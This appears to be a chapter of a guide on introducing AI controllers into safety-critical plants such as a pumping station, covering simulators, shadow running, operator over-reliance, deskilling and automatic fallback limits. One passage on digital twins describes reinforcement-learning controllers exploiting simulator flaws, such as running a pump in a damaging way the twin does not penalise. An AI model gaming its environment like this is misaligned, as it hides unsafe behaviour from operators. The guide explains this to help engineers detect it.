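Manual changes by operators add some variety to the data, but they can mislead. If staff raised the pump speed whenever the fire brigade phoned, and nobody logged the calls, a high speed would look like a cause of falling levels. Varying the old controller's speed at random by a harmless amount, perhaps 2%, would avoid this problem, but the data would support estimates only for an AI that stays within 2% of the old speed.

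### An "advisor mode" study from 2025

When researchers want to test an action that isn't in the logs, they often use a model to predict its result. Wu, Cao and Cao (2025), in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes*, did this for a rotating drum that warms and moistens tobacco in a cigarette factory. The drum is not safety-critical, but it responds slowly and its raw material varies, as is true of many safety-critical plants. The controller had to hold the hot air at 66.5°C, the moisture of the outgoing tobacco at 18.2% and its temperature at 58.5°C. The data were recorded every second during several months of production of one brand. Wu and colleagues fitted an initial model to 32 batches and tested the controller on 16 others.

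At each step of the "advisor mode" simulation, the controller took the recorded state, chose an action and used its own model to predict the next state. The simulation then discarded the prediction and moved to the next recorded state. The controller's action could generally differ from the recorded one by no more than 10%.

They scored the results with the process capability index, Cpk, which is the distance from the average to the nearer specification limit, divided by three standard deviations. Engineers usually want a value above 1.33, but in the factory's own records the median Cpk for outgoing moisture was well below 1. The controller's predicted values were clearly better for all three quantities.

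That result compares predictions with measurements, which favours the controller. Real moisture readings include sensor noise and disturbances that the model's predictions leave out, so the predictions would vary less, and score a higher Cpk, even if the controller were no better than the operators. The same model also chose the actions and evaluated them, so an error in the model would not show up in the score. Tobacco spends five to eight minutes in the drum, or 300 to 480 readings, but the simulation returned to the recorded state after each step, so the controller never had to deal with the later effects of its actions.

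The 10% limit made the test easier too, because it kept the controller close to decisions the factory had already made. In live use, the controller would have no such decision to follow and would have to search past batches for similar situations, a step the test skipped. As written, the method also treats all seven inputs to the drum as adjustable, although two, the moisture of the incoming tobacco and the total water added so far, are only measurements. Unless the software held those two fixed, part of the predicted gain came from changes nobody can make.

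Wu and colleagues chose this design because live experiments are often infeasible, and they describe the gains as potential. The study provides reasonable support for running the controller in shadow mode but only weak support for letting it open a valve.

### Simulators and digital twins

A simulator calculates how the process would respond to the AI and carries the result forward to the next decision. For the reservoir, a basic one needs only a single line of arithmetic:

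new level = old level + (water delivered − water used) ÷ 1,000 m²

Customers hardly react to the pump speed, so engineers can take the water use from the records and calculate only the level. The AI's fifteen hours of low pumping would then leave the level at 2.4 m, and the problem would be obvious after one run.

A digital twin is a simulator that engineers keep matched to one plant by using data from that plant. Some twins are based mainly on the laws of physics. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) extended a physics-based model of the cooling system of Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, so that AI controllers could practise on simulated valves, pumps and cooling towers.

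Other simulators combine physics with learning from records. NATS, which controls most of the UK's airspace, is building a digital twin with the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter to train and test AI air traffic controllers. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a mixture of replay and simulation, much like the one for the reservoir. Aircraft outside a chosen sector follow their recorded tracks. Once an aircraft enters the sector, the AI gives it instructions and a model calculates its flight until it leaves the airspace.

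The flight model produces a range of plausible paths, because real controllers don't know an aircraft's exact weight or how quickly its pilot will respond. The AI can look up the wind forecast but not the wind that actually moves the simulated aircraft. Both features stop the AI from relying on precision it would not have in real traffic. The simulator can run a single sector at about 50 times real speed, which matters because reinforcement learning takes thousands of hours of practice.

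The twin still makes errors. Pepper and colleagues compared its most likely paths with a week of real traffic from July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, against 1,009 for the standard industry model. But if an error of 566 feet per minute lasted for two minutes, the predicted altitude would be off by 1,132 feet, which is more than the 1,000 feet that controllers normally keep vertically between aircraft.

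The team also reproduced 31 exercises from NATS's college for trainee controllers. Instructors had suggested that position errors below 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles sideways would hardly affect the conflicts between aircraft, and the average error in every exercise was well within those limits. This is good evidence that the AI is tested on the same problems as the trainees, but because the twin was imitating the college's simulator, it doesn't show how closely the twin matches real aircraft.

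*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a twin's accuracy from its fidelity. Accuracy is how closely the twin's output matches the data, and fidelity is how realistically it represents the system, including whether anything relevant is missing. A reservoir twin could predict the level to the centimetre and still omit the standby pump. Such omissions matter most for resilience, because a test can't show how the AI copes with a breakdown the twin can't produce. For example, Pepper and colleagues leave radio failures and intrusions into the airspace to future work. Keane and colleagues set out the evidence needed to claim that the twin is good enough for its intended use, but they do not yet make that claim.

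Reinforcement learning adds another problem, because trial and error is an effective way to find flaws in a simulator. If the pumping station's twin leaves out the overheating of a pump at very low flow, the AI may learn to run the pump that way, since doing so has no penalty in the twin. When an AI scores well in a twin, engineers therefore need to check that its strategy makes physical sense, especially if it runs the plant in an unfamiliar way.

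Two controllers are easier to compare in a simulator than in a live trial, because both runs can start from the same state. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) analyses a rule-based controller and a reinforcement-learning controller that each ran in simulation and in a real factory. The learned controller was stable in both settings. In the factory, researchers kept the production mode and heat demand the same, but the runs still started from different states, which made the totals hard to compare.

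### Real hardware and real time

Simulators often pause until the AI responds, but a real plant keeps running. NATS ran into this problem when it put its AI controllers through the college's exam in January 2025. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation services, NATS researcher Richard Cannon says the team had to limit how far ahead one AI controller could plan so that it could keep up with the exam. That controller then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon blames a lack of processing power and considers the underlying design sound.

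Each AI controller sat three half-hour runs in front of qualified assessors. All of them failed the first round of exams. One that follows hand-written rules received "Unsatisfactory" in all four competencies. By August it had reached "Satisfactory" in three of the four, close to a pass, according to Pepper and colleagues. The exams covered rule-based and optimisation-based controllers but not those trained by reinforcement learning, so they do not yet show how a learned controller would perform.

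A hardware-in-the-loop rig is designed to find such timing problems before the AI reaches the plant. Engineers connect a controller of the same model as the plant's to a real-time simulator. The simulator produces the electrical signals that the sensors would send and receives the commands meant for the pump. The engineers can unplug the level gauge, delay a message by three seconds, or restart the AI's computer halfway through a command, without risk to the town.

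CISA recommends such rigs as a later step of testing outside the live plant. It suggests that software copies of the controllers can speed up the work when physical effects don't matter. But the rigs connect real electronics to a simulated water system, so if the simulation is based on a wrong assumption about the pipes, the test won't reveal it.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, the AI works for the first time with live readings, which are uncleaned and can arrive late, out of order or not at all. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) suggests that this exposes faults that isolated tests miss. The paper reports an experiment on upgrades to AI agents that act through a physical body, such as robots. On average, isolated testing found 48 faults per run and shadow running found another 25, about a third of the total. Isolated tests found none of the cases in which an agent became unstable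 while retrying a failed action, because these depended on live timing. The proportions would differ at a waterworks, but errors that depend on timing are plausible in any plant.

The log needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct each decision months later. It should contain the time, the readings exactly as the AI received them, the model version, the speed the AI chose and how long it took to choose. It should also contain the speed the old controller set and the levels and pressures that followed. The log must also record when the AI gave no answer, because otherwise a model could crash every night and still appear faultless. CISA asks for AI decisions to carry a different identity from those of people and other machines, so that investigators can tell them apart.

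Some controllers need an adjustment before they can run in shadow. Many add up past errors, so that a small shortfall gradually leads to a stronger response. In shadow that response never reaches the pump, so the shortfall remains, the sum keeps growing and the logged choices become absurd. Engineers can prevent this by feeding the AI the pump's actual speed. Each logged choice then shows what the AI would do next in the current situation, but the log doesn't show how a whole night would have gone with the AI controlling the pump.

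With one decision a minute, the station logs 1,440 a day. If the AI and the old controller differ on 5% of them, that makes 72 disagreements a day, too many for a small team to review. Engineers can discard differences too small to matter, group consecutive ones into episodes, and start with the episodes that would have brought the level or pressure closest to a limit. Reviewers then sort the episodes by cause.

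| Finding | Example at the pumping station | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI lacked information | It relied on a pump that was out for repair | Add pump status to its inputs |
| The AI was wrong | It took a stuck gauge for a steady level | Correct it and keep the case for future tests |
| The old controller did worse | It raised the speed just before demand fell | Count it as a possible benefit |
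| Reviewers cannot tell | Both speeds look reasonable | Try both in the simulator and leave the case open |

Reviewers judge more fairly if they don't know which choice came from the AI. They should also look at a sample of cases where the AI and the old controller agreed, because an AI trained on that controller's records may have learned its mistakes.

### Two shadow trials

Shadow running can show whether a forecast is right. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes an example from social services. In September 2022, a model listed 100 people at risk of becoming homeless within a year, while the existing process continued to decide who received help with rent. By August 2023, 22 of the 100 had used homelessness services. The list had little overlap with the people the existing process would have helped, so that help probably did little to distort the count. The shadow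 run did not test whether rent assistance would have kept those 22 people housed, and the researchers planned a randomised trial to study the effect of assistance.

A controller's benefit depends on what happens when someone acts on its output. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes two generations of an AI controller for heating and cooling a building, both run only in shadow. The work exposed several practical faults. One corrupt reading fell within the permitted range, so it passed the range check and distorted the forecast. The exported data lacked the status of the fans, and the AI had never been trained on one type of fan unit.

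These discoveries are useful, and the operators of a pumping station would want to make them at the same stage. But the energy saving can't be confirmed until the AI operates the valves and a live meter measures the result. The planned pilot would compare alternate days and automatically reduce the AI's authority if necessary. That experiment is less risky in a building than at a waterworks, because a bad day leaves people cold rather than without water.

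### How long to run in shadow

A shadow run needs to last long enough to include the conditions in which a mistake would matter, some of which are seasonal. A run at a pumping station needs at least a full year to include a dry summer and a winter with frozen pipes, and a year with a mild winter may still prove little. The building controller's baseline covers less than two years at one site.

Other conditions occur at random. If a large main bursts once a year on average, a three-month run has a 78% chance of missing a burst, a one-year run 37% and a three-year run 5%. Power cuts, failed gauges, large fires and lost communications also matter to the station. If bursts and these four conditions each occur independently once a year on average, a one-year run has only about a 10% chance of including all five. The confidence gained from a long run without failures is a separate matter, because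 it depends on the number of hours and not on what happened in them.

Few owners will wait years for every required condition to occur, so they have to produce some themselves. They can replay old incidents, create faults on a hardware-in-the-loop rig, or switch off a sensor feed to the AI while the old controller keeps its own. A list of the required conditions, with the date the AI encountered each one and whether the event was real or staged, is more informative than the number of months the AI has spent in shadow mode.

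If the vendor retrains the model in the eighth month, the evidence collected until then is about the old version. The station can run the new version on the logged inputs to see where its choices differ from the old one's, but it has to check for timing faults on live data again.

### Shadow trials with simulated consequences

Even a shadow run of many years has the same main limitation as replay, because the AI's decisions don't affect the reservoir. The old controller keeps the level near 3.0 m, so the AI rarely chooses a speed when the level is 2.4 m, and never when its own decisions have brought the level there. The operators also don't have to respond to the AI's decisions.

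NATS and the Turing Institute plan to narrow this gap by combining live data with their twin. Karp and Iannotta describe the trial, which NATS scheduled for 2026, in *Aerospace America*. Live flight data flows only one way, from the operations room to a cloud system for researchers. There the AI gives instructions to digital copies of the aircraft, which respond as the twin predicts, while human controllers direct the real ones. The team then compares the AI's performance with the controllers'. Unlike in an ordinary shadow run, the AI has to deal with the consequences of its earlier instructions.

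The comparison will not be simple, because the digital and real traffic begin to diverge once the AI turns an aircraft that the human controller left alone. After a few minutes the AI and the controller are solving different problems, so reviewers have to judge the whole session instead of matching instructions one by one. Human controllers in neighbouring sectors see only the real aircraft, so they can't react to what the AI does and don't have to sort out the traffic if it hands aircraft over in an awkward order.

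In preparatory trials, the AI directed recorded traffic between 20,000 and 30,000 feet above London while human controllers handled the layer above. The Turing Institute called the results "promising", and the controllers' comments helped make the twin more realistic. In January 2026, Keane and colleagues wrote that the live data link was still under development and the live trial was still an aim. By early December, neither partner seemed to have published results from the live trial.

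After the trial, the team intends to look at more modest uses of AI than controlling aircraft, such as decision support for human controllers. Even if the trial succeeds, it will not lead directly to AI that controls aircraft. The Turing Institute told Karp and Iannotta that such a system would "rightly" take a very long time to regulate.

### How a good offline result can weaken the plant

An AI with no authority can still harm resilience if managers change how the plant runs because of its results. Suppose that in a replay of last year's data, a new model reduces the average error of the daily demand forecast from 120 cubic metres to 50. A manager concludes that the station no longer needs so much stored water and lowers the normal level from 3.0 m to 2.6 m to save energy, which cuts the reserve from 1,000 cubic metres to 600.

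Then a main bursts and loses 150 cubic metres an hour for five hours before a crew can close it off. If the reservoir had started at 3.0 m, it would have fallen to 2.25 m, which is still safe, but it starts at 2.6 m and falls to 1.85 m. The replay results barely showed this risk, because two such days in a year, each with an error of 750 cubic metres, would raise the average error only from 50 to about 54 cubic metres.

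The manager wrongly assumed that the reserve existed only to cover forecasting errors. Power grid operators hold some reserve against forecasting errors and some against the sudden loss of a large power station, and a better forecast is a reason to reduce only the first. Nobody has ever divided the pumping station's metre of water this way, so all of it can look like slack.

Offline results for controllers can hide the same trade-off. In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), an AI that runs industrial air compressors used about 4% less energy than the existing controller. It also kept the average pressure lower, which leaves less air in reserve when a compressor fails. The saving may still be worthwhile if the factory's tools can work at much lower pressures. In the Frontier simulator of Naug and colleagues, the cooling-tower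 reward counts only power use, so an AI trained on it gets no reward for keeping spare cooling capacity.

A sensible rule is to leave reserves, spare equipment and maintenance intervals unchanged during offline analysis and shadow running. Any later reduction should be a separate change that must be safe without the AI. Otherwise, rollback may be impossible. A pumping station can switch off an AI forecast in a minute, but if it has sold its standby pump because of that forecast, a replacement could take months to arrive.

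## AI advice to operators and the loss of manual skill

If the AI at the pumping station does well in shadow running, the owner can start showing its output to the operators. This is the advisory stage, and the operators still decide every pump speed. But the advice can affect how closely they watch the plant and, over several years, how well they can run it without help.

### From recommendation to action

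Suppose the AI recommends a pump speed once an hour, because no operator could check a new recommendation every minute. The operator compares the recommendation with the reservoir level, the likely demand and the condition of the pumps, then accepts or rejects it. If the operator accepts it, they enter the speed and the old controller keeps the pump at that speed. The log from shadow running now also records the operator's decision, the reasons for it and how long the operator took to decide.

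TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, already uses a tool called GridOptions to recommend ways of relieving overloaded lines. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) describes the advice as flowing only from the tool to the operator. Operators can check such advice in simulations, which grid engineers already use to test their own ideas before acting on them.

Operators need time to check AI advice, and the process they control limits how much they have. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, use the term "last time to decide" for the latest moment an action can begin and still take effect before the deadline. If a shortfall will bring the reservoir to its lowest safe level in ten hours, and a technician needs two hours to arrive and start the standby pump, the last time to decide is eight hours after the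 shortfall begins. Advice that appears after seven and a half hours leaves the operator 30 minutes to check it.

How well operators check the AI's recommendations matters as much as how good the AI is. If 2% of recommendations are unsafe and operators catch half of them, they carry out the other 1%. At one recommendation an hour, that is about 88 unsafe actions a year, or one every four days. Suppose the vendor then halves the AI's error rate to 1%, and the operators, who now see fewer mistakes, check less carefully and catch only one in ten. Unsafe actions fall only to 0.9% of recommendations, so the station is hardly any safer. The errors operators miss are also likely to be the plausible ones, since people catch the absurd ones first.

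### Measuring reliance and alarm load

Over-reliance means accepting advice that the operator should have rejected, and is measured by the share of wrong recommendations that operators accept. Under-reliance means rejecting advice that would have helped, and is measured by the share of correct recommendations that operators reject. The overall acceptance rate is easier to collect but is a poor measure of either. If 2% of recommendations are unsafe, a perfect operator has an acceptance rate of 98%, and one who clicks "accept" without reading has a rate of 100%.

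Live operation often doesn't show whether an operator was right to accept or reject a recommendation. The effect of a rejected recommendation is never seen, and a slightly unsafe one may cause no harm if it is accepted when conditions are calm. Engineers can get better data by planting errors among correct recommendations in a simulator. The errors should be rare, because people tend to miss a larger share of them when they seldom occur. At a realistic error rate of 2%, a test with 20 errors requires 1,000 recommendations. Even then, if operators catch ten of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 27% to 73%.

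Such a test should score what people do, because they may notice a problem without dealing with it. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment with 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The researchers secretly disabled the automatic failure warnings and made one altimeter show the wrong height. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but 12 still followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Those 12 included all five pilots who never checked it against the other altimeters. At the pumping station, an operator might similarly say that a recommended speed looks odd and then enter it anyway.

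Under-reliance usually does less harm, because the plant runs as it did before. It becomes serious when the AI detects something the operators cannot, such as a burst main an hour before the level gauge shows it.

Advice also competes with the plant's alarms for the operator's attention. The basic measure of alarm load is the number of alarms per operator per hour, but the busiest ten minutes need to be measured separately because an average hides the flood of alarms that follows a fault. A common target in process plants is no more than about one alarm every ten minutes, or 72 in a twelve-hour shift. If the AI adds 40 alerts to a shift, they use up more than half of that allowance and, at three minutes each, take two hours to check. An overloaded operator may accept advice without checking it or ignore it altogether.

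### Bainbridge's argument

Over-reliance can vary from one shift to the next. Loss of skill is slower, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why automation tends to cause it. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which may be "an arbitrary collection of tasks". The operator must check that the automation is working correctly and, if it isn't, take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual control skills, and finding the fault requires cognitive skills. Operators keep these skills by using them, but the automation now does the everyday work that used to give them practice.

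The work left to operators is also the hardest. Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts more difficult, in a line quoted in Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020). Losing skill also weakens monitoring. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) explains that a supervisor without the skill to do the task would not know what to look for.

At the pumping station, an operator used to plan each day's pumping from the weather and last week's figures. With the AI, the operator approves a plan instead. Suppose the AI fails three years later, on the day a main bursts. The operator now has to plan around a leak of unknown size, which is harder than planning for an ordinary day, and hasn't made a plan in three years. Entering the recommended speeds by hand every hour doesn't maintain this skill, because it doesn't exercise the operator's judgement.

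### Pilots

Aviation has the longest record of research on this problem, because autopilots and flight computers took over much of the flying decades ago. Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. On average, the pilots flew all five below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate, although they believed they were still highly skilled. This is a good reason not to rely on operators' own estimates of how well they could run a plant by hand.

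Casner and colleagues distinguished hand skills from thinking skills in a study of 16 pilots, who had an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two of the pilots practised at least sometimes with all the automation off. They mostly handled the aircraft well, but when they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the approach.

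Gillen compared pilots with a certification standard, while Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in operation. A pilot can fall short of the first measure but be adequate by the second, so Gillen's results do not necessarily contradict the finding that hand skills survive. Neither study tested the same pilots before they began to use automation, so the loss of skill is an inference from how they flew afterwards.

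Recent practice seems to matter more than long experience for manual flying skill. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent flying predicted performance better than total flying hours did.

Some thinking skills fade more than others. *Cognitive Skill Degradation*, a US government report on work from 2022 to 2024, compared eight current pilots with eight who had not flown for 6 to 12 months and eight who had not flown for 12 to 24. Gathering information, combining it and making estimates seemed more vulnerable than planning and communication. The knowledge that faded most was of how the autopilot and flight computer work and interact. The groups were small, and the report concluded that time away was not the only cause. Still,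 the result suggests that operators need practice with the AI's failure modes as well as with the pumps.

### Colonoscopy

The best-known evidence on AI itself comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those in the three months after.

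Before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The AI may not be the only cause of the fall in detection. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long they spent looking. Examinations with AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the earlier 28.4%. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, something else may have changed in those months.

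Three months is also a short time to lose a skill that these doctors had built up over an average of 27 years. They may have kept the skill but become less attentive. If so, the effect could wear off quickly.

A Norwegian trial gives some support to that explanation. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

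| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any loss might disappear once people stop using it. But the trial can't rule out a lasting loss, because the experienced doctors' results are compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. The AI also did not help these doctors find more polyps, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

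*Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, still found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Together, the two studies make a temporary drop in skill plausible, but they do not show whether years of use would cause a permanent one.

### Control rooms

No control-room experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured operators' manual skill before and after they began receiving AI advice. The closest recent work, *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026), surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators considered automation essential because wind and solar power have made the grid more volatile, but they worried about its reliability, about stress and about the skills they would need.

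*Being in Control* (Svensson, 2025) gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same survey. Twelve of the 15 respondents expected more automated tools to make their work more efficient, and nine were optimistic about them. Nine were dissatisfied with their current tools. One complained that the alarm system gives many events the same priority. Another wondered whether staff would "keep the manual fallback procedures fresh".

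The survey shows that operators share Bainbridge's concern, but not whether they have lost any skill. Its questions covered attitudes towards automation in general, including AI. Contacts at the grid companies passed the questionnaire on to an unknown number of people, so the response rate can't be calculated. Even if the 15 respondents had been a random sample, nine optimists among them would be consistent with anywhere from about a third to five-sixths of all operators being optimistic.

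Practising manual skills can't restore manual operation once a process has become too fast for people. The Nordic electricity market is moving from 60-minute to 15-minute trading periods, and an operator responsible for balancing the grid wrote that people can't repeat their present manual work every 15 minutes. In such cases, the fallback has to be conventional automation.

### What transfers to industrial control

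The split between hand skills and thinking skills probably applies to plant operators too. Setting a pump speed takes a few keystrokes, so manual dexterity hardly matters. Operators mostly keep track of the plant's condition and work out what has gone wrong, which is a concern because the 747 pilots were weak at both. Recent practice is likely to matter for operators as well.

The owner of a waterworks can't use the drop of six percentage points in the adenoma detection rate to predict how many faults the staff will miss. Looking for polyps is a visual search that a doctor repeats many times a week, while a plant operator may go months without a serious fault. The Polish doctors also did nearly half of their later examinations without AI. Operators who get AI advice every hour of the year have no such practice and could lose more skill.

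A slow process can partly make up for lost skill. An operator with ten hours of water in the reservoir can read the manual, phone a retired colleague and try again, so even one who is out of practice may recover in time. A pilot close to the ground doesn't have that time, nor does an operator at a chemical plant where the temperature can run away in minutes.

Many plants have run on conventional controllers for decades, so their operators may already have lost much of their manual skill. An owner who first tests that skill after the AI is introduced could blame the AI for an earlier loss. The owner should therefore run a manual drill before advisory use begins, as a baseline for later drills.

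### Are the intermediate stages the most dangerous?

Bainbridge's argument leads to an objection to introducing AI in stages, which is that the intermediate stages could be more dangerous than either manual operation or full automation. Operators stay in practice when they run the system manually, and full automation doesn't depend on their attention. In the intermediate stages, they are responsible for catching errors but have less and less practice at it.

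This objection holds if operators catch too few of the AI's unsafe recommendations. Suppose that operators without AI choose an unsafe speed 0.5% of the time. If 2% of the AI's recommendations are unsafe and operators catch half of them, advisory use doubles the share of unsafe actions to 1%. A later AI that acts alone and makes an unsafe choice only 0.1% of the time would be safer than both. But if operators caught 90% of the unsafe recommendations, the share under advisory use would fall to 0.2%, less than half the manual rate. At a catch rate of 75%, advisory use would produce the same share of unsafe actions as manual control. The owner can estimate the catch rate by planting errors in a simulator.

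Cars provide evidence on a much larger scale. Driver-assistance systems steer, brake and accelerate while the driver supervises, and drivers tend to stop paying attention. In a month-long study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, drivers with a lane-centring system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end as at the beginning. The US road-safety regulator reviewed 956 crashes in an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact.

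This shows that supervision often fails, but not that supervised automation is worse than ordinary driving, because the regulator's count has no matching figure for drivers without Autopilot. The Insurance Institute made that comparison in 2024 using crash and insurance records, and found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. For full automation, a 2025 study by researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. So the evidence from cars supports half of the objection. Full automation can be much safer than partial automation, but partial automation seems about as safe as manual driving.

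Partial automation can be safe, as airliners show. For decades, autopilots have done most of the flying under human supervision, and scheduled flights are among the safest forms of transport. Airlines achieve this by putting two trained pilots in the cockpit and testing them regularly in simulators, safeguards that car drivers lack.

Evidence from cars applies only partly to advisory AI in a plant. A driver-assistance system acts unless the driver intervenes, so an inattentive driver can let its errors through. Advisory AI changes nothing until the operator acts, and if the operator is inattentive, the old controller keeps running as before. Inattention is therefore a stronger objection to the next stage, bounded control, in which the AI acts by itself. That stage needs an automatic fallback that doesn't depend on a person's attention.

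The other difference is that a fully automated car in difficulty can usually pull over and stop, but a waterworks has to keep supplying water. If its AI fails, someone still has to run the pumps, perhaps after years without operating them. An owner who skipped the intermediate stages would therefore face Bainbridge's problem sooner, and with less experience of how the AI fails.

### Whether drills, rotation and task design preserve skill

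The usual reply to the objection is that people can keep their skills if the owner arranges for them to practise. The comparison of long-haul and short-haul pilots supports this in general, but there is less evidence for particular methods.

Drills help only if they resemble the failures that occur. Seven of the 16 pilots in Casner and colleagues' experiment said they at least sometimes practised responding to puzzling instrument readings in their regular training. They handled the three planted failures no better than the other pilots did. With so few pilots, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, but the researchers suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. Pumping station operators who rehearse the same power cut every spring could have the same problem.

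Rotation means alternating between work with AI and work without it. *Flying the Needles* suggests that long-haul pilots could occasionally fly short-haul routes, though it did not test the effect. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors were in effect on a rotation, with AI on some days and not on others, yet their detection rate without AI still fell. If AI caused the decline, regular work without AI was not enough to prevent it. The Norwegian results tentatively suggest that longer periods without AI might work better, but nobody appears to have compared different schedules.

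Designers try to structure tasks so that operators keep thinking while the AI is running. In the 747 simulator, pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, and the wandering accounted for roughly 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Staying engaged may preserve skill, or weaker pilots may be more easily distracted. Casner and colleagues themselves doubt that people can get much better at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

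A more promising approach is to have the operator choose a pump speed before the AI comments on it. The operator then makes a real decision every hour, and the log shows what people would have done without advice. If each choice takes two extra minutes, this adds 48 minutes of work a day. Mussi and colleagues describe a similar option for railway control, in which an AI assistant can validate the dispatchers' own suggestions. Asking the operator first won't suit decisions that have to be made within seconds, and no long trial seems to have tested whether it preserves manual skill.

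### Designing a manual drill

A manual drill is a planned exercise in which operators run the system with the AI switched off. A single type of drill can't cover everything they may need to do, and some faults are too dangerous to create in a live plant.

| Drill | Switched off | What operators practise | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | AI | Choosing pump speeds for a whole day | Live station |
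| Fault-finding | AI and its alerts | Working out why the level is falling when a gauge has stuck | Simulator |
| Hand control | AI and the old controller | Running the pumps and reading gauges on site | Live station |

The hand-control drill needs the most care. The pressure shutdown stays on throughout. The staff start with the reservoir at 3.0 m and end the drill if it falls to 2.7 m, which leaves seven hours of water at a shortfall of 100 cubic metres an hour. Early drills should avoid hot days and planned maintenance, but later ones need to include busy periods, because real failures can happen then too.

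Simulator training alone is not enough to maintain manual skills. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports that most of the more than 20 airlines surveyed favoured manual practice on real flights. Sunjoo Advani, who presented the results, called simulator training "very forgiving" because it lacks real weather, traffic, fatigue and surprise. A waterworks simulator may also leave out problems such as a sticking valve or a phone number that no longer works.

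No study has established how often plant operators need to practise. An experiment from 1971, which Casner and colleagues summarise, found that pilots' cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly after four months without flying, so a drill every three months is a reasonable starting point. Whatever the interval, it has to apply to each operator rather than to the station as a whole. If a station has 12 operators and one of them takes the controls in each monthly drill, each gets a turn only once a year. Giving everyone a turn every three months would take four drills a month.

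The staff should not know in advance which fault they will face. Useful scores include the time until someone notices the problem, the time until the team identifies the right cause, and the lowest level the reservoir reaches. The owner can compare these scores over time. Asking operators how confident they feel is a poor substitute, as the pilots' high opinion of their own skill in Gillen's study shows.

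Staff also need to be able to make mistakes in drills without being penalised. Halldale reports that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear that the airline's flight-data monitoring will flag their mistakes, and that many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying with passengers on board. Less experienced pilots practise least. If a plant used drill scores in annual appraisals, its weakest operators would have the same reason to avoid drills. Those operators should instead get extra practice with an experienced colleague beside them. If the team still can't complete the hand-control drill, the station has no manual fallback, and the owner should correct that before letting the AI control the pumps.

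## Limited direct control with automatic fallback

Once the staff have shown they can run the pumps without the AI, the owner can move to bounded control and let the AI set the pump speed itself. Engineers have three main ways to stop unsafe speeds automatically, and often combine them.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed output limits | The AI's command | The same command, cut off at a minimum and a maximum | A permitted command can be wrong for the situation |
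| Safety filter | The AI's command, the state of the process and a model of it | The closest command that the model shows to be safe | The model is wrong, or no safe command exists |
| Simplex | The state of the process, and commands from the AI and a fallback controller | One of the two commands | The switch comes too late, or the fallback fails |

### Fixed limits on the output

The pumping station might accept only speeds between 60% and 90% of the maximum, and changes of no more than five percentage points a minute. If the AI sends a command for 100%, the station caps the speed at 90%. The check takes a few lines of code and needs no sensor or reservoir model, so very little can go wrong with it.

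Its weakness is that it ignores the water level. A speed of 60% may be right at three in the morning but leave the station 100 cubic metres an hour short in the evening. If the AI holds that speed for ten hours of such demand, the reservoir falls from 3.0 m to 2.0 m even though no command breaks a limit.

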